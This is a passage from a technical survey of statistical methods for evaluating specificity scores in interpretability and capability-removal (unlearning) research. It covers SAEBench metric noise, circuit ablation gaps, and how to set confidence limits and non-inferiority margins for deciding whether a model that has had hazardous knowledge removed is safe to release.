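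Xu and Sun tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight moral dilemmas that they had not used to build the vectors. They decided in advance that an average specificity below 1/12, or half a point on the 6-point scoring scheme, was too small to be useful. Telling the models which framework to use separated the scores by 0.74 to 0.98, but the vectors hardly separated them. In each model, they tried three ways of building the vectors at two strengths, and the highest upper confidence limits for the three models were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. At the greater strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% to 31% of cases.

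The vectors' similarity explains much of this. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguished it from the rival vector. The rest seemed mainly to represent a request to apply some ethical framework.

The same experiment shows why a difference between two scores needs a control. Random directions lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian score unchanged, which looked like a shift towards Kantian ethics about a tenth as large as the effect of prompting. A direction meant to separate the two frameworks did no better than random directions at its natural length. At larger strengths, it had a quarter to four-tenths of the effect of prompting without making the answers much worse, compared with at most an eighth for a random direction.

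The method can also detect real selectivity. Xu and Sun built vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, which had much less in common than the main ethical vectors did. At twice their natural length, the tone vectors had an average specificity of 0.22 to 0.28. Converting the scores to log-odds or ranks did not change the conclusions about the ethical vectors.

The cancellation works only if the generic part of both vectors affects a given score equally. This seems to have failed in one model, OLMo, where a pair of vectors built from the frameworks' names alone reached an average specificity of 0.12. Both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, but the Kantian one lowered it more, so the apparent specificity came from a difference in strength. The scoring is also a weakness because, although a second AI judge reached the same conclusions, its Kantian scores correlated with the first judge's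 at only 0.22 to 0.34.

Unlearning researchers could adapt the design by using one method to remove biology from one copy of a model and cybersecurity from another, then comparing the two copies on both a biology test and a cybersecurity test. If the copies scored 0.35 and 0.52 on biology, and 0.40 and 0.30 on cybersecurity, the average specificity would be 0.135. This would be good evidence that the choice of target mattered, but it would not show how much general damage the method did, because damage common to both copies cancels out.

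## How noisy published selectivity metrics are

Most papers report a contrast score from a single evaluation, so readers cannot tell how much it would change if someone ran the evaluation again. The most direct evidence on this comes from SAEBench, the benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated six of its evaluations with new random seeds, followed the scores as autoencoders trained, and compared them with the truth on artificial data. (The audit leaves out SAEBench's unlearning score, which needs a chat model.)

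### TPP and SCR

In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the model's activations by adding up one direction for each active feature. If a concept has a few features of its own, setting them to zero should remove that concept and leave others intact, and two SAEBench scores test whether it does.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations. The experimenter trains one probe for each of several professions, finds the features that matter most to the dentist probe, say, and sets them to zero. Then

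TPP = drop in the dentist probe's accuracy − average drop in the other probes' accuracy

and the reported score averages this over the professions. If the dentist probe loses 6 points and the others lose 1 on average, the score is 0.05. TPP is therefore an ordinary T − C.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The experimenter sets the gender features to zero and tests the probe on data where gender and profession are unrelated:

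SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If zeroing the features raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 and an unbiased probe gets 0.95, SCR is 0.20, so a fifth of the removable bias is gone. SCR is a recovery fraction like those used in activation patching. It has no separate term for collateral damage, but zeroing features that also carry information about profession would lower the accuracy in the numerator.

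### Five evaluations of the same autoencoder

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one autoencoder with about 65,000 features, which Google had trained on the middle layer of a small Gemma 2 model. The autoencoder stayed the same, so any spread in its scores is reseed noise. For comparison, the table includes sae-probes, which is a single accuracy rather than a contrast. It measures how well a probe recognises a concept from only a few features.

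| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, 10 features zeroed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |

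The last column gives the score difference needed to conclude with 95% confidence that two autoencoders differ when each is evaluated once. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s, where s is the standard deviation of one run. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which makes the threshold 3.93s. For TPP with 10 features, the threshold is larger than the score.

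Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold. Chanin reports a threshold of about 1.6s with three seeds per autoencoder and 1.0s with five, but the formula in the same paper gives 2.3s and 1.5s. For TPP with 50 features, the threshold would therefore fall from 0.083 to about 0.048 with three seeds and 0.031 with five.

These noise figures are rough because each comes from only five runs. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, so TPP's 39% could be 23% or more than 100%. The noise also differs between autoencoders. Chanin repeated the test on three others, and the standard deviations run from 0.003 to 0.015 for TPP with 10 features and from 0.007 to 0.060 for SCR with 500 features. Both ranges are wider than the variation of up to about twofold that Chanin describes. Anyone using these scores should measure the noise on their own autoencoder,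 which Chanin also recommends for careful comparisons.

### Why the percentages can mislead

TPP's standard deviation is 0.010 at both 10 and 500 features, but its noise as a percentage of the mean falls from 39% to 2.8% because the mean rises from 0.025 to 0.345. When a score is close to zero, this percentage can be large even if the standard deviation is small.

How much noise matters when comparing autoencoders depends on how far apart their scores are. Another autoencoder in the audit was trained on the same layer but has only about 16,000 features. Its average SCR with 10 features is 0.287, against 0.174 for the wider one. This gap of 0.113 is more than three times the smallest trustworthy difference, so one run of each would usually be enough to tell them apart. On sae-probes with one feature, both average 0.763, so that metric cannot distinguish them even though its relative noise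 is only 0.2%.

TPP separates this pair with 500 features (a gap of 0.055) but not with 10 (a gap of 0.012). The percentages do indicate the better setting here, but that is because the gap is larger with 500 features while the noise is about the same.

### Agreement between training seeds

A researcher who wants to know which design is better also has to allow for luck in training. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder, a nested design in which the first part of the feature list must also work on its own. The versions differed in one setting, the number of nested widths sampled at each training step. Each was trained from three random seeds and scored at nine checkpoints. Chanin then divided the variance of each score between these sources:

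| Score | Version | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, 10 features | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| TPP, 500 features | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| SCR, 10 features | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SCR, 500 features | 5% | 40% | 54% |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 27% | 8% | 65% |

In simulations of pure noise, the version's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. It exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores, four of which measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

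For SCR with 10 features, the data show no sign of a real difference between versions. Each version's average comes from three seeds, so training randomness alone would make the variance between those averages about a third of the seed variance, or 15% of the total variance. The measured figure is 9%. A different version also scored best on each of the three seeds, although with four versions this would happen 38% of the time by chance.

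TPP with 500 features ranks the versions much more consistently, even though it looks worse in the table. The same version ranked first with all three seeds, and the rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.87. Most of the variance in its scores is between checkpoints, and some of that is a steady trend shared by all the versions rather than noise. The share of variance between versions is therefore a poor estimate of how reliably the averaged score ranks the versions.

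### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained four more autoencoders, of two quite different designs, on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. With 50 or more features zeroed, TPP fell during training for all four. With 500 features zeroed, the drop was 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. SCR with 10 features, the standard setting, fell for two of the four, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

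These declines don't show how an untrained autoencoder compares with a trained one, because the slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens. Chanin nevertheless takes them as clear evidence of a bad metric, on the grounds that they imply an untrained autoencoder is better. In a separate check with 10 features, an autoencoder with random weights scored about zero on both TPP and SCR, while the trained one scored 0.046 on TPP and 0.208 on SCR.

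Longer training could also make concepts harder to isolate while improving reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider autoencoders rebuild activations better but that most designs score lower on SCR as they get wider. They suspect that a wide autoencoder splits one concept into many narrow features, so zeroing a fixed number of features removes less of the concept. If longer training has the same effect, which nobody seems to have tested, a score that falls during training could be accurate.

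### Artificial data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of real models, so Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 autoencoders on these activations and measured how closely each one's decoder directions matched the known ones. A good score should rank the autoencoders in roughly the same order as this measurement does.

| Score | Correlation with the match to true features | Agreement between training seeds (real model) | Trend in training (real model) |
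|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, 10 features | −0.03 | −0.20 | up for all four |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.60 | 0.87 | down for all four |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.65 | −0.20 | down for two of four |
| SCR, 500 features | −0.64 | −0.33 | down for all four |

Reliability and validity are separate problems for these scores. TPP with 500 features gives a stable ranking, but it is unclear whether the ranking is right. SCR with 10 features follows the truth fairly well across 35 varied autoencoders, but it cannot rank four similar ones. More seeds would help SCR with 10 features rank similar autoencoders. They would not help TPP if the score measures the wrong thing, and for SCR with 500 features they would only make it clearer that worse autoencoders get higher scores.

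Two further checks count against the scores. TPP with 10 features had a correlation of 0.42 on concepts that the autoencoders were too small to represent, where a good score should have none. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, got a lower SCR with 10 features than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders did.

Chanin also emphasizes SCR's results on other artificial models, where its correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each of those figures comes from only five trained autoencoders. A rank correlation across five pairs of unrelated values has a standard deviation of 0.5, so this range is much weaker evidence than the correlation of −0.64 from 35 autoencoders.

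The paper recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR, and it treats sae-probes as the most reliable score in the suite. This advice is a problem for anyone who wants to remove capabilities, because the probes use only the encoder's output and their score does not reflect whether the decoder works. When Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder so that each feature wrote in the wrong direction, the autoencoder became useless for editing a model, but its sae-probes score stayed at exactly 0.881. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. TPP also fell, from 0.046 to 0.004, but with three noisy runs of each, the drop is not statistically clear.

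### Whether subtraction or division caused the failures

The audit does not show that either operation caused the problems. SCR's denominator is the gap between the biased and unbiased probes. This gap does not depend on how many features the experimenter zeroes, so it cannot explain why the correlation with the truth changes from 0.65 with 10 features to −0.64 with 500. The change must come from the numerator, perhaps because zeroing 500 features destroys information about profession along with the bias.

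For TPP, Chanin reports only the difference between the drop in the targeted probe and the drop in the others. We therefore can't run the obvious test, which is to compare the noise in the score with the noise in its two parts.

The datasets and probes may also contribute to the noise. Both scores use only two datasets and train their own probes, and the details of that training matter. In a version of the artificial test that included some deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one, raising the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64 reduced SCR's correlation with the truth from 0.79 to 0.54. sae-probes uses 113 datasets and chooses its probe settings by cross-validation, and Chanin suggests copying both practices.

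### RAVEL, where subtraction removes most of the noise

Another contrast in the same audit, from RAVEL, has some of the lowest reseed noise. RAVEL tests whether an experimenter can change one fact about something in a model's outputs without changing others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language Parisians speak. The experimenter copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then measures cause and isolation. Cause is how often the intended fact changes, and isolation is how often the other facts stay the same.

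Karvonen and colleagues define the final disentanglement score as the average of the two scores. The appendix of Chanin's paper describes isolation as the combined score, but the published means fit the original definition, since (0.676 + 0.736) / 2 = 0.706.

If T is the cause score and C is how often another fact changes, isolation is 1 − C. The average is then

disentanglement = (T + 1 − C) / 2 = 0.5 + (T − C) / 2

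so it is a difference score, halved and moved up by 0.5. (An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, so 0.5 is the score for doing nothing.) With independent errors, its standard deviation would be half of √(0.019² + 0.018²), or 0.013. The measured value is 0.001.

| Standard deviation over five seeds | 65,000 features | 16,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.019 | 0.008 |
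| Isolation | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Disentanglement, if errors were independent | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Disentanglement, measured | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Implied correlation between errors in T and C | 0.99 | about 0.85 |

The likely explanation is how SAEBench chooses which features to copy. It trains a mask on 7,000 examples, half aimed at changing the intended fact and half at preserving the others. One seed may produce a mask that changes both the intended fact and the others more than another seed's mask does. Near the best compromise between the two goals, a mask that changes slightly more gains about as much on cause as it loses on isolation, so the average hardly changes. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, the cancellation depends on tuning every run for something close to T − C, and we should not expect it from a method tuned for something else.

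The difference also distinguishes autoencoders better than its parts do. Across the four autoencoders trained on 1.5 billion tokens, their spread on disentanglement was 2.6 times the variation between successive checkpoints, compared with 1.0 times for cause and 0.7 times for isolation. Among the four similar Matryoshka versions, differences between versions accounted for 25% of the variance in disentanglement, 2% in cause and 10% in isolation. This is the opposite of the usual psychometric result, in which a difference is less reliable than its parts. Even so, the rankings from different training seeds had an average correlation of only 0.20, so low reseed noise did not make the score reliable for choosing between close variants.

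### Reliability of head edits and steering effects

Several other studies measured how repeatable the effects of interventions are, but mostly for the individual effects that make up a contrast score rather than for the score itself.

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, edited one attention head at a time, removing the part of its output that points along the head's value vector for the current word. They measured the change in the model's prediction loss on two separate sets of documents and correlated the effects across heads. Each correlation, r, describes the reliability of half the data. The last column shows the estimated reliability of both halves together, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r).

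| Model | Documents per half | Correlation between halves | Estimated reliability of all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 64 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The figures are low because the effect of an edit on the loss is hard to measure, not because the models are generally unstable. A purely structural measurement of the same heads, the angle between the output and the value vector, was much more reliable, correlating at 0.99 between halves in the three smaller models.

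A contrast could easily be less reliable than this. Suppose someone measured a collateral effect for the Pythia-410M heads as reliably as the target effect (0.69), and the two effects correlated at 0.4. If their spreads were equal, T − C would have a reliability of about 0.49.

The correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 that Ong and colleagues found for steering are also for single effects, and they probably overstate how reliable a contrast would be. They come from comparing whole tables of effects, in which some behaviours respond strongly to almost any steering. Those differences between behaviours raise the correlation but don't help to rank the steering vectors by their effect on one behaviour.

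A single pattern, roughly a shift between elaborate and terse answers, also explains about 64% of the variance in the effects in these tables. This pattern is probably among the most repeatable parts of the data, but subtracting one effect from another would cancel much of it wherever both behaviours follow it to a similar degree. The difference could therefore be much less reliable than either effect.

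### Errors from a shared baseline

Agreement between experiments can also be too high when they reuse the same "before" measurement. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined whether independent training runs improve the same problems, using 18 further-trained versions of two small math models. The training added ability, but the arithmetic is the same for removal. The gain on a problem is the success rate after training minus the success rate before, and every run subtracted the same estimate of the "before" rate.

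If the estimate of the original model's success rate on a problem is too low by e, every run's gain on that problem is too high by e. The covariance between two runs' gains then includes the variance of e, so the runs seem to agree more than they do. The error is not trivial, because the study focused on problems that the original model rarely solves. With a true success rate of 5%, 256 attempts give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, while the average gains for the Qwen runs ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 points.

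Duan repeated the analysis with separate "before" samples for the two sides of each comparison. The study reports the square root of the reliability, so the first two rows below show its figures squared.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of average gain, shared baseline | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Reliability of average gain, separate baselines | 0.64 | 0.71 |
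| Correlation of one run's gains with another's, shared | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of one run's gains with another's, separate | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Removing the shared error explains only part of the drop. The separate baselines for the Qwen model used 64 attempts instead of 256, which doubled their standard error, and this extra noise would lower the agreement by itself. The reliability with a well-measured baseline is therefore probably between the two figures.

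In removal experiments, error in a shared baseline cancels out when someone ranks methods applied to one model, but it matters when each item has its own baseline. If a researcher asks whether the same questions are hard to remove with two unlearning methods, an error in a question's original score enters T for both and makes the methods look alike. The same happens when a researcher compares two methods across many models but tests each original model only once. Splitting the "before" samples, as Duan did, avoids the problem.

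### Circuit specificity under two kinds of ablation

The way an experimenter disables a component can also affect a contrast. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five models for the circuits behind six tasks, such as addition and science questions. They then measured a specificity gap:

gap = drop on a task after ablating its own circuit − average drop on the same task after ablating the other tasks' circuits

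This is a contrast score with both terms taken from the same test, so unequal test scales aren't a problem, although one circuit could still do more general damage than another.

They built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks, the two main kinds of unit in each layer) and from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. In the main experiments they set the chosen parts to zero. Zero may be an abnormal value for a component, so they repeated the tests with mean ablation, which substitutes the part's average activation on altered prompts. The table gives the gaps, in accuracy points, for circuits found by one of their two search methods.

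| Model | Components, zero | Components, mean | Neurons, zero | Neurons, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 1.7 | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 2.9 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.7 | 26.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | 0.4 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 1.6 | 29.4 | 36.1 |

The main conclusion, that the neuron circuits are specific to their tasks and the component circuits are not, holds under both zero and mean ablation. The five models also rank in the same order by neuron gap under both, but their order by component gap is almost reversed. Qwen3 has the most specific component circuits with zero ablation and the least specific with mean ablation, while Llama 3.2 3B goes from last to first.

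The underlying effects are consistent, with the individual drops in accuracy under the two kinds of ablation correlating at 0.97 for these component circuits. But the gaps between them are at most a few points, and with 200 test questions per task, sampling error alone could move a model's average by about a point. Li and Subramani likewise note that gaps so close to zero leave little signal to correlate. As with the psychologists' reaction times, the difference between two well-measured effects can be mostly noise. The neuron circuits do not have this problem because their gaps are large and vary widely between models.

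The search method affected the gap more than the kind of ablation did. With zero ablation, the other search method found component circuits with an average gap of 5.4 points instead of 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap was 13.1 points instead of 0.4, so results from the same model and six tasks could support opposite claims about whether its component circuits are specific.

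## What to measure and report for a safety decision

Even a perfectly measured contrast score would not settle whether a model is safe to release, because it leaves out how much of the hazardous skill remains. Suppose a developer tests two candidates on four-choice questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous test, before | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Hazardous test, after | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| T | 0.43 | 0.45 |
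| C | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| T − C | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Answers still known, allowing for guessing | 3% | 27% |

The difference scores are equal, and B has the larger target effect. But B started with more knowledge and retains about ten times as many of the answers as A. A developer worried about misuse would prefer A and might refuse to release B.

### A limit on what remains and a margin for what is lost

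The first test sets a limit on the accuracy that remains on the hazardous questions. A low measured accuracy could be luck, so the upper end of a confidence interval has to be below the limit. For an accuracy p on n questions, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

On 1,000 questions, Model A's accuracy of 0.27 has a standard error of 0.014 and an upper bound of 0.293. If the limit is 0.30, Model A passes and Model B fails, because Model B's upper bound is 0.476.

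Someone has to judge how much remaining knowledge is acceptable, because statistics alone cannot set the limit. A limit of 0.30 allows a model that can answer about 7% of the questions and guesses the rest. A score far below the 0.25 expected from guessing also needs an explanation, because a model can only score that low by refusing, breaking the answer format or avoiding correct answers it can identify.

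The second test is a non-inferiority test, which checks that the upper bound on the collateral loss C is below a stated margin. Suppose A's loss of 0.010 has a standard error of 0.006, calculated from the same questions before and after the removal. The upper bound is 0.010 + 1.645 × 0.006, or about 0.020, so A passes if the margin is 0.03.

### Why a non-significant loss proves little

Many papers test whether the loss of general ability differs significantly from zero and, if it doesn't, report that the method preserved general ability. But with few test questions, even a large loss will rarely be statistically significant. The table shows the same measured loss with three different standard errors.

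| Measured loss | Standard error | Significant (two-sided 5% test)? | Upper bound | Below a margin of 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.020 | no | 0.043 | no |
| 0.010 | 0.006 | no | 0.020 | yes |
| 0.010 | 0.003 | yes | 0.015 | yes |

The experiment in the first row is the least informative, yet a researcher could describe it as showing no significant loss. The loss in the last row is real but small enough to accept.

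*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026), a study of shortening prompts before sending them to a model, reports both kinds of test. The drop in answer quality was not significant (p = 0.21), but that alone does not show that the drop was small. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point on a 15-point scale showed that the drop was smaller than the margin (p = 0.010). The published statistics imply a drop of about 0.35 points with a standard error of 0.28, so the test would have failed with a margin of half a point. Researchers therefore need to set the margin before they see the results.

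*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, is as good as the original. None of the claims came with a margin stated in advance or with released question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim.

TOFU's forget quality has a related weakness, because a small forget set makes high p-values, and so good scores, more likely.

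### When a model must pass every test

If a model must pass both tests to be approved, no correction for multiple testing is needed. A model that retains too much of the hazardous skill passes the first test at most 5% of the time, and a model with too much collateral loss passes the second at most 5% of the time. Because approval requires passing both, the chance of wrongly approving a model with either fault is at most 5%.

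Requiring a model to pass both the hazardous test and the control test makes good models fail more often. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the errors are independent, it passes both 64% of the time. With one hazardous test and ten control domains, it passes all eleven only 9% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing all eleven, it needs a 98% chance on each.

The 5% guarantee applies to one candidate. If a developer tries 20 settings that all leave the model exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the hazardous test, assuming independent errors. The developer can avoid this by choosing a setting before testing it on new questions, or by using a stricter threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections across every comparison, including ones the researcher might prefer to leave out.

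### Choosing the number of questions

For the collateral test, the number of questions depends mainly on how many results change between the original and the modified model. If d is the share of questions that change in either direction, m is the margin and δ is the true loss, an 80% chance of passing requires about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / (m − δ)²

Singh uses this formula with δ = 0 for a two-sided equivalence test. There it gives only about 60% power, but it is correct for the one-sided test needed here. On MMLU, the median share of results that changed after compression was 14%, which gives:

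| Margin | True loss | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 962 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 2,164 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 8,656 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 8,656 |

Halving the gap between the margin and the true loss quadruples the number of questions needed. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would raise the second figure from 2,164 to 7,727.

Harder tests do not necessarily need more questions. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compression typically changed only 4.8% of results, so 749 questions would be enough for a margin of 0.02. Capability removal could change more or fewer answers than compression does, so a pilot run is the best guide to how many questions are needed.

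The hazardous test has no "before" score to pair with, because the limit applies to the final accuracy. For a true accuracy p, the test needs roughly 6.2 × p(1 − p) / (limit − p)² questions. With a true accuracy of 0.27 and a limit of 0.30, that is about 1,350. With 1,000 questions, Model A would pass about two-thirds of the time. If its true accuracy were 0.29, the test would need nearly 13,000 questions, so certifying a model just under the limit is rarely practical.

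When a model's answers vary between attempts, collecting several answers per question also makes scores more precise. In a 198-question example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. For hazardous questions, though, average accuracy understates what a user who asks repeatedly could obtain. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts.

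### Related questions

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found a standard error three times as large when it accounted for this grouping.

Suppose Model A's 1,000 hazardous questions come from 200 scientific papers, five from each, and results on questions from the same paper correlate at 0.3. The variance of A's score is then 2.2 times (1 + 4 × 0.3) what it would be if the questions were independent. The standard error rises from 0.014 to 0.021 and the upper bound from 0.293 to 0.304, so A no longer passes. TOFU's smallest task is a more extreme case, with 40 questions about only two authors (1% of the total), so it provides little evidence about how well a method would remove knowledge of anyone else.

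Repeating the training does not add independent test questions. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a small model on synthetic preference data (pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer) with eight random seeds and tested it on 160 questions per task. On a task that required structured commands, accuracy fell by 3.52 points. The 90% interval based on variation between seeds was a drop of 2.47 to 4.56 points, within the chosen margin of 5 points. But the 45 lost answers fell on only 17 questions, and the interval based on variation between questions reached 5.31 points, which exceeded the margin. Yuan required both intervals to be within the margin, so the task failed.

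When a safety decision compares scores with a fixed limit, the difficulty of the questions can also change the result, even if it does not change the rankings. If the hazardous questions happen to be unusually hard, every model scores lower and the ranking may stay the same, but more models fall below the limit and pass. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2025) distinguishes relative error, which affects comparisons between the things measured, from absolute error, which also includes the overall difficulty of the questions. A release decision depends on the absolute error. The study, which covered 1,517 pupils grouped by teacher and school district, also found that leaving out a level of grouping made district-level gains look more reliable than they were.

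*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If Model A always gives the same answers, its accuracy on the 1,000 benchmark questions is exactly 0.27. The upper bound of 0.293 is for the wider population, which matters more because a malicious user will not ask only benchmark questions.

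### Repeated training runs

Random seeds enter an unlearning experiment twice, when researchers train the original model and when they unlearn from it. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show that with I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

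Repeating unlearning on the same original model reduces only the variance from unlearning, not the variance from training that model. To measure both, researchers trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on each classifier. For a method called UNSIR, the average variance in accuracy on a forgotten class was 38.6 squared percentage points from training and 22.9 from unlearning. With these variances, the average of ten unlearning runs on one original model would have a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Running unlearning once on each of ten original models would reduce it to 2.5.

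A deterministic method can be especially misleading because it gives the same result every time on the same original model. SSD, for example, had no variation between unlearning runs but a standard deviation of about 21 points between original models. Lanyon and colleagues got this result after correcting an error in SSD's code, but they had not retuned the method. They also tested language models on TOFU with five training seeds, and the results for gradient ascent covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes.

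Training usually costs more than unlearning, so several unlearning runs per original model can still be worthwhile. The most efficient number is about

J = √[(σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning and testing)]

If the two variances are equal and training costs four times as much, J is 2. Stronger removal may require more seeds. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), intervals across four seeds were narrow for the first few unlearning steps, then widened steadily.

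A developer who wants to release one finished model only has to test that model, because the results from other seeds don't affect its hazards. Variation across seeds matters when the developer wants to approve a method and apply it to future models without testing each one as thoroughly.

### Estimating T and C together

A hierarchical model treats the true effects of several methods as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. It then moves each noisy measurement towards what is typical for the group. For method j, the model for T and C together is

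- measured (T, C) = true (t, c) + errors with covariance Sⱼ
- true (t, c) = a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ

and the best estimate of the true pair is

μ + Σ(Σ + Sⱼ)⁻¹ × (measured pair − μ)

With only one effect, this reduces to the earlier correction for the winner's curse. The joint version also uses the correlation between t and c. Suppose the methods in a group average 0.30 on T and 0.04 on C, and their true effects have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.03 and a correlation of 0.8. Also suppose every measurement has an independent standard error of 0.02, and one method has a measured T of 0.40 and C of 0.01.

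| | Measured | Adjusted separately | Adjusted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.390 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| T − C | 0.390 | 0.377 | 0.351 |

A method in this group that removes 0.40 would typically have a C of about 0.064. A measured C of 0.01 is therefore probably too low, and the joint model raises the estimate to 0.038.

The adjustment assumes that nothing besides the measurements distinguishes one method from the others. If this method uses a new technique that really does spare general skills, the adjustment will wrongly remove much of its advantage. It also assumes a normal distribution, which is doubtful when a few methods fail catastrophically or when scores bunch near the guessing rate. Eight methods are too few to estimate Σ well, so a careful analysis would also include the uncertainty in Σ, which this formula ignores.

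Researchers often use a beta-binomial model for accuracies, in which each task has its own chance of a correct answer and those chances follow a common distribution. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses one to make the estimates less noisy for tasks with few questions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies the same kind of model to prompt templates, to estimate how much a system's performance depends on wording when there is only money for a few trials.

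These statistical models are useful for comparing methods and planning experiments. In a release test, however, they can make a dangerous model look safer by pulling the estimate of its remaining accuracy towards the lower accuracies of other models. The test against the limit should therefore use the candidate model's own results.

### Other questions and other reference answers

A confidence interval reflects only the chance variation from sampling questions of one kind, so it leaves out how much the score would change with a different kind. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), who introduced the JensUn method, asked each question in 15 wordings, with and without unrelated examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Measured accuracy after unlearning was up to 43% higher than when they asked each question once.

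Worst-case scoring also raised the original model's accuracy by 31%, because more attempts give any model more chances to be right. On a four-choice test, a model guessing independently on 15 wordings would be right at least once 99% of the time. Worst-case scoring therefore needs open-ended questions, which Singh and colleagues used, and a limit set specifically for worst-case scores.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tested whether forgetting extends to related text. They used three models, three sets of text to forget (a fantasy novel, toxic comments and the biology material from WMDP) and two unlearning methods, which gave 18 unlearned models. For each original model and text, they built a set of 100 related sentences in three steps:

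1. They trained a copy of the original model further on the text to be forgotten.
2. They generated sentences that the copy found more probable than the original model did, which suggests that the sentences share information with the text.
3. They kept fluent sentences whose internal representations in the model were far from those of the text.

They then calculated seven common unlearning metrics on both the forgotten text and the related sentences. In 61.1% of the 126 comparisons, the averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, usually showing less forgetting on the related sentences. For the novel, the gap was similar in four repeated runs with different seeds.

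Jia and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult sentences, so the 61.1% does not estimate how often unlearning fails on related text. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to forgetting, because the models themselves wrote the related sentences, which may be easy to predict even for a model that never saw the forgotten text. Comparing the drop from the original model on both sets would help separate these explanations. The metrics also gave conflicting results. On the biology material, all six models appeared by one metric to have forgotten the related sentences better than the original text.

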